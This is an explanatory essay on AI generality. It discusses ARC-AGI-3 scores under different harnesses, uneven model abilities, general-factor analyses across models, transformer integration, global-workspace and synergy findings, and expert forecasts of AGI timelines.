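GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same hidden games with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it has written for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features the developer designed.

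In the official ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action, as The Decoder explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company retained the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first.

The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on the hidden games at each setting for how much the model reasons.

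| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The setting hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter. It made a large difference with the Standard harness, but not a consistent one, since the "low" setting scored worse than "none". This suggests that GPT-6 Astra could usually work out the rules of a game, and that its main difficulty under standard conditions was recovering its own understanding from its notes, which would also be hard for a person who forgot their reasoning after every move.

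The Standard harness is better for measuring progress because it treats all developers' models alike. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking, and its extra features contain no information about the games. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future general AI to manage with the Standard harness.

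At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public and, for each level, include only those who completed it. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after AI could solve the games.

The model still cost far more per game than human players did. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. The developer's price covers much more than electricity, so it isn't directly comparable with that estimate, but the gap gives some support to the claim that differently organised machines may need far more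 resources than brains do. Costs can also fall quickly. The same model cost about $26,100 to reach 62.7% with the Standard harness, so keeping the reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost.

By mid-November, models from three companies had scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The score listed for GPT-6 Astra is its Provider Adapter score, so comparing these later scores with 62.7% could mix the two tests.

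The best AI systems can now adapt to games of this kind, but ARC Prize does not claim that they have reached general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and much of people's work has none of these.

### Uneven abilities

Other results on the same list show that models with similar scores on one kind of task can differ widely on another. The benchmark's two earlier versions consist of still puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on the first version, and scored 83.9% and 81.7%, respectively, on the second. On the interactive games, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small 2.6%. Different harnesses might explain part of this 28-fold gap, but retaining the reasoning only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Inkling 2 Small fits Barbey's description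 well, since it scored high on the puzzles but very low on the games.

The leading models are uneven too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect results on the games, scored 29.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than double the previous version's 27.6%. Anthropic says the improvement extends to robot tasks it never explicitly trained the model on. If so, this transfer is more impressive than transfer between games, though Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out training on similar tasks.

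Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The phrase describes a system that matches or beats people at many tasks but fails at others that seem no harder.

Such failures often occur in long tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra stops during long jobs to ask odd questions and repeats steps in loops. The model also did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding tasks. Duncan's account would attribute such trouble to weak control, but users' complaints are poor evidence for that diagnosis. An OpenAI employee attributed part of the disappointment to changes the company made in the last days before the release.

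Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a long, open-ended task more carefully in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. If the agents' research were acceptable 60% of the time, two independent attempts would both fail 16% of the time. Developers have also released stronger models since. Still, the results are informative because the agents had the technical skills but did not produce worthwhile research with them.

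A newer model has shown a similar weakness in biology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed their task within 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited only loosely relevant work and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing research.

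These failures weaken the claim that present systems have human-level generality, but their cause is unclear. Poor research judgement could reflect a lack of integration, but it could equally reflect training. A developer can check automatically whether a program runs, while deciding whether a research idea is worth pursuing takes an expert and may take years. Training would then provide much more feedback on engineering than on judgement. Better feedback should help only if training is the problem.

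### A general factor across models

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI by treating each model like a person taking a battery of tests. An early attempt was *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that study used 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. With that average correlation, the first principal component must account for at least 56% of the variance.

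*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found an average correlation of 0.73 between test scores and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They also needed a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the share at 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks.

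All these shares are well above the 40% or so typical of human test batteries, which might seem to make AI models more "general" than people. But the share depends on how much the test-takers differ in the first place. Suppose a model's score on every benchmark is the sum of its scale, meaning the amount of computing and data behind it, and a skill specific to that benchmark. Scale varies between models with a variance of 3 and each specific skill with a variance of 1, and none of them is related to any other. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and the first component of ten benchmarks accounts for

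(1 + 9 × 0.75) / 10 = 77.5%

of the variance. If researchers include only models of similar scale, so that its variance is 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 and the share to 28%. The models work in exactly the same way in both cases.

Real samples mix small models with the largest ones, so they span a very wide range of ability. They also include many models from the same few companies, often with similar training data, so 156 models provide less independent evidence than 156 people would. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had higher general scores, with diminishing returns. They conclude that other characteristics must matter too. The quality of the training data is an obvious candidate, and it would raise scores on many benchmarks without any special internal organisation.

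Their paper's full title raises the question of whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. A pupil who has worked through every past exam paper may do well in all subjects without being good at new problems. Language models train on so much text that a benchmark of knowledge or school mathematics may measure mainly what they have absorbed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly concludes from its 75% figure that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing, and proposes tests of more basic and distinct abilities instead.

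One pair of benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* appears to be an exception to the general pattern, as scores for writing code and for difficult general knowledge correlated at only 0.04. However, the analysis included correlations based on as few as five models, and a correlation of 0.04 across five models would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.87 to 0.89.

The factor still has some bearing on the sceptical argument. If AI progress came from adding narrow skills one at a time, models could easily be strong on one benchmark and weak on the next, and the correlations would be low. High correlations suggest that developers' changes usually improve many abilities together. They don't show that any single model is general, because this factor, like the human g, describes only differences between those tested. All 156 models could fail completely at some kind of task without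 changing the factor, since a test that everyone fails can't correlate with anything.

### How a transformer combines information

The integration part of the argument is about what happens inside one model. A transformer represents each piece of text by a long list of numbers, its internal state, which passes through a series of layers. Attention lets each piece draw on other pieces. For every pair, the layer calculates a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the information that the pieces offer:

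weight of piece j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(scores).

Suppose a piece of text has relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three pieces of text, which give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three have values of 6, 3 and 0 for some feature, attention returns their weighted average, about 4.7. In the sentence "Maria filled the kettle because she wanted tea", a high weight between "she" and "Maria" would carry information about Maria to the pronoun. Each layer has many of these mechanisms, called attention heads, which can track different relationships at the same time.

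The layer then adds the result to the internal state:

new state = old state + what the layer contributes.

Because each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, later layers can use what any earlier layer contributed. A fact about chemistry, the grammar of the sentence and the user's instructions can all affect the same state. This is very different from a collection of separate programs, each with its own skill and no access to the others.

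The design makes integration possible, but training determines how well a model does it. A badly chosen weight can bring in the wrong information or leave out what matters. Information also moves through the layers in only one direction, whereas signals in the brain loop back. A model can return to an earlier idea only by writing out its reasoning step by step and reading it back as new input. This may help explain why losing its reasoning after each move hurt GPT-6 Astra so much.

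### A shared workspace

Global workspace theory describes a more specific kind of integration, in which most of the brain's processing is automatic and goes on separately, while a small part becomes available to the whole system for describing, reasoning and planning. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have developed something that works in a similar way.

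Their method looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. As Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the method measures how internal activity affects what the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. For example, if increasing a pattern of activity by one unit raises the model's score for "river" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another, and lowers it by 1 in a third, the average effect is 1. The pattern therefore tends to favour "river", even if the word doesn't appear in a particular answer. The team calls the patterns it found this way the J-space, and reports that they have all five properties it expected of a workspace.

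The researchers selected the patterns by their effect on words, so the method partly explains why the patterns are available for report, one of the defining features of a workspace. The evidence that a model also uses them for reasoning matters more. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so the technique works outside Anthropic, but this falls well short of repeating the whole study.

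Anthropic also invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the theory. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. The two are experts, but their comments are not fully independent of Anthropic's study, because they discussed it with one of its authors over several rounds and the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions.

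Global workspace theory is mainly about conscious access rather than why some people score higher than others on intelligence tests, and a workspace does not require consciousness. A workspace matters to the sceptical argument because it would make the same information available for many purposes, which a bundle of isolated skills can't do. A workspace has more in common with Duncan's control system, or with the bottleneck in process overlap theory, than with Barbey's whole-network organisation. The finding would be stronger evidence of generality if models with a better-developed workspace also adapted better to new tasks.

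### Synergy in the middle layers

Another group of researchers has compared models with brains by measuring synergy, the information that two parts provide together and neither provides alone. They divide the information that two sources give about some outcome into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic.

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer, so all of the information is synergistic. Now suppose the question is how the first coin landed, and the second person has a photograph of that coin instead of a coin of their own. Either the coin or the photograph gives the answer, so all of the information is redundant.

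*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) describes a "synergistic core" in the human brain, made up of the default mode network and networks for executive control. Regions for sensation and movement show less synergy. Language models have a comparable layout. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that synergy dominates in their middle layers and redundancy in their early and late ones. The pattern appears in attention heads and in the experts of mixture-of-experts models. Networks with random weights don't have it, so it must result from training.

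Researchers can also test whether the core matters by switching parts of it off, which they can't do to healthy people. Removing synergistic attention heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones did. This is closer to a lesion study than to a brain scan, with the advantage that researchers choose where the damage goes. Part of the result is to be expected, though, because if several heads carry the same information, losing one should do little harm, whatever the information is for.

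The resemblance to the brain is also loose. A language model's first layers process incoming words and its last layers choose the next word, so almost any network of this kind would naturally combine information in the middle. The statistical pattern it shares with the brain therefore need not come from the same mechanism. The brain's synergistic core is notable for its high global efficiency, but people whose functional networks are more efficient at rest don't score noticeably higher on tests of g, so a machine could resemble the brain in this respect and still lack whatever makes people intelligent.

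Even so, the synergy results make it hard to argue that present models have no meaningful integration. A sceptic could still argue that they lack the flexible reorganisation that Barbey emphasises. To test this, researchers could record which parts of a model work together during familiar tasks, see how that pattern changes when the model is given a new task, and check across many models whether the change predicts success. Unlike brain researchers, they could then alter the pattern and see whether performance changes too.

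### Forecasts and their grounds

Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the views of experts and of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of general AI by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

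These dates depend on a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. One persistent weakness, such as poor research judgement, could therefore delay the date by years. The survey took place in April and May, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

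The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more weight to measured trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven doublings, which would take 28 to 32 months at that pace, or around five years if each doubling took twice as long. The calculation also assumes that progress on tasks researchers can easily score carries over to open-ended work. The two research papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues give some reason to doubt this.

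Neither forecast is derived from a theory of where intelligence resides in the brain. The trend comes from tests of AI systems. The survey collects people's overall judgements and defines its target in terms of occupations. Some members of the panel may well have had the brain in mind, but the medians don't show whether this affected the forecasts. Anyone using a theory of the brain to revise either date would have to predict where progress should stall. A sceptic might predict that larger models will keep improving at separate skills but stop improving at tasks that require them to combine those skills in new ways. On ARC-AGI-3, which was designed to test adaptation to new tasks, scores have so far risen instead.
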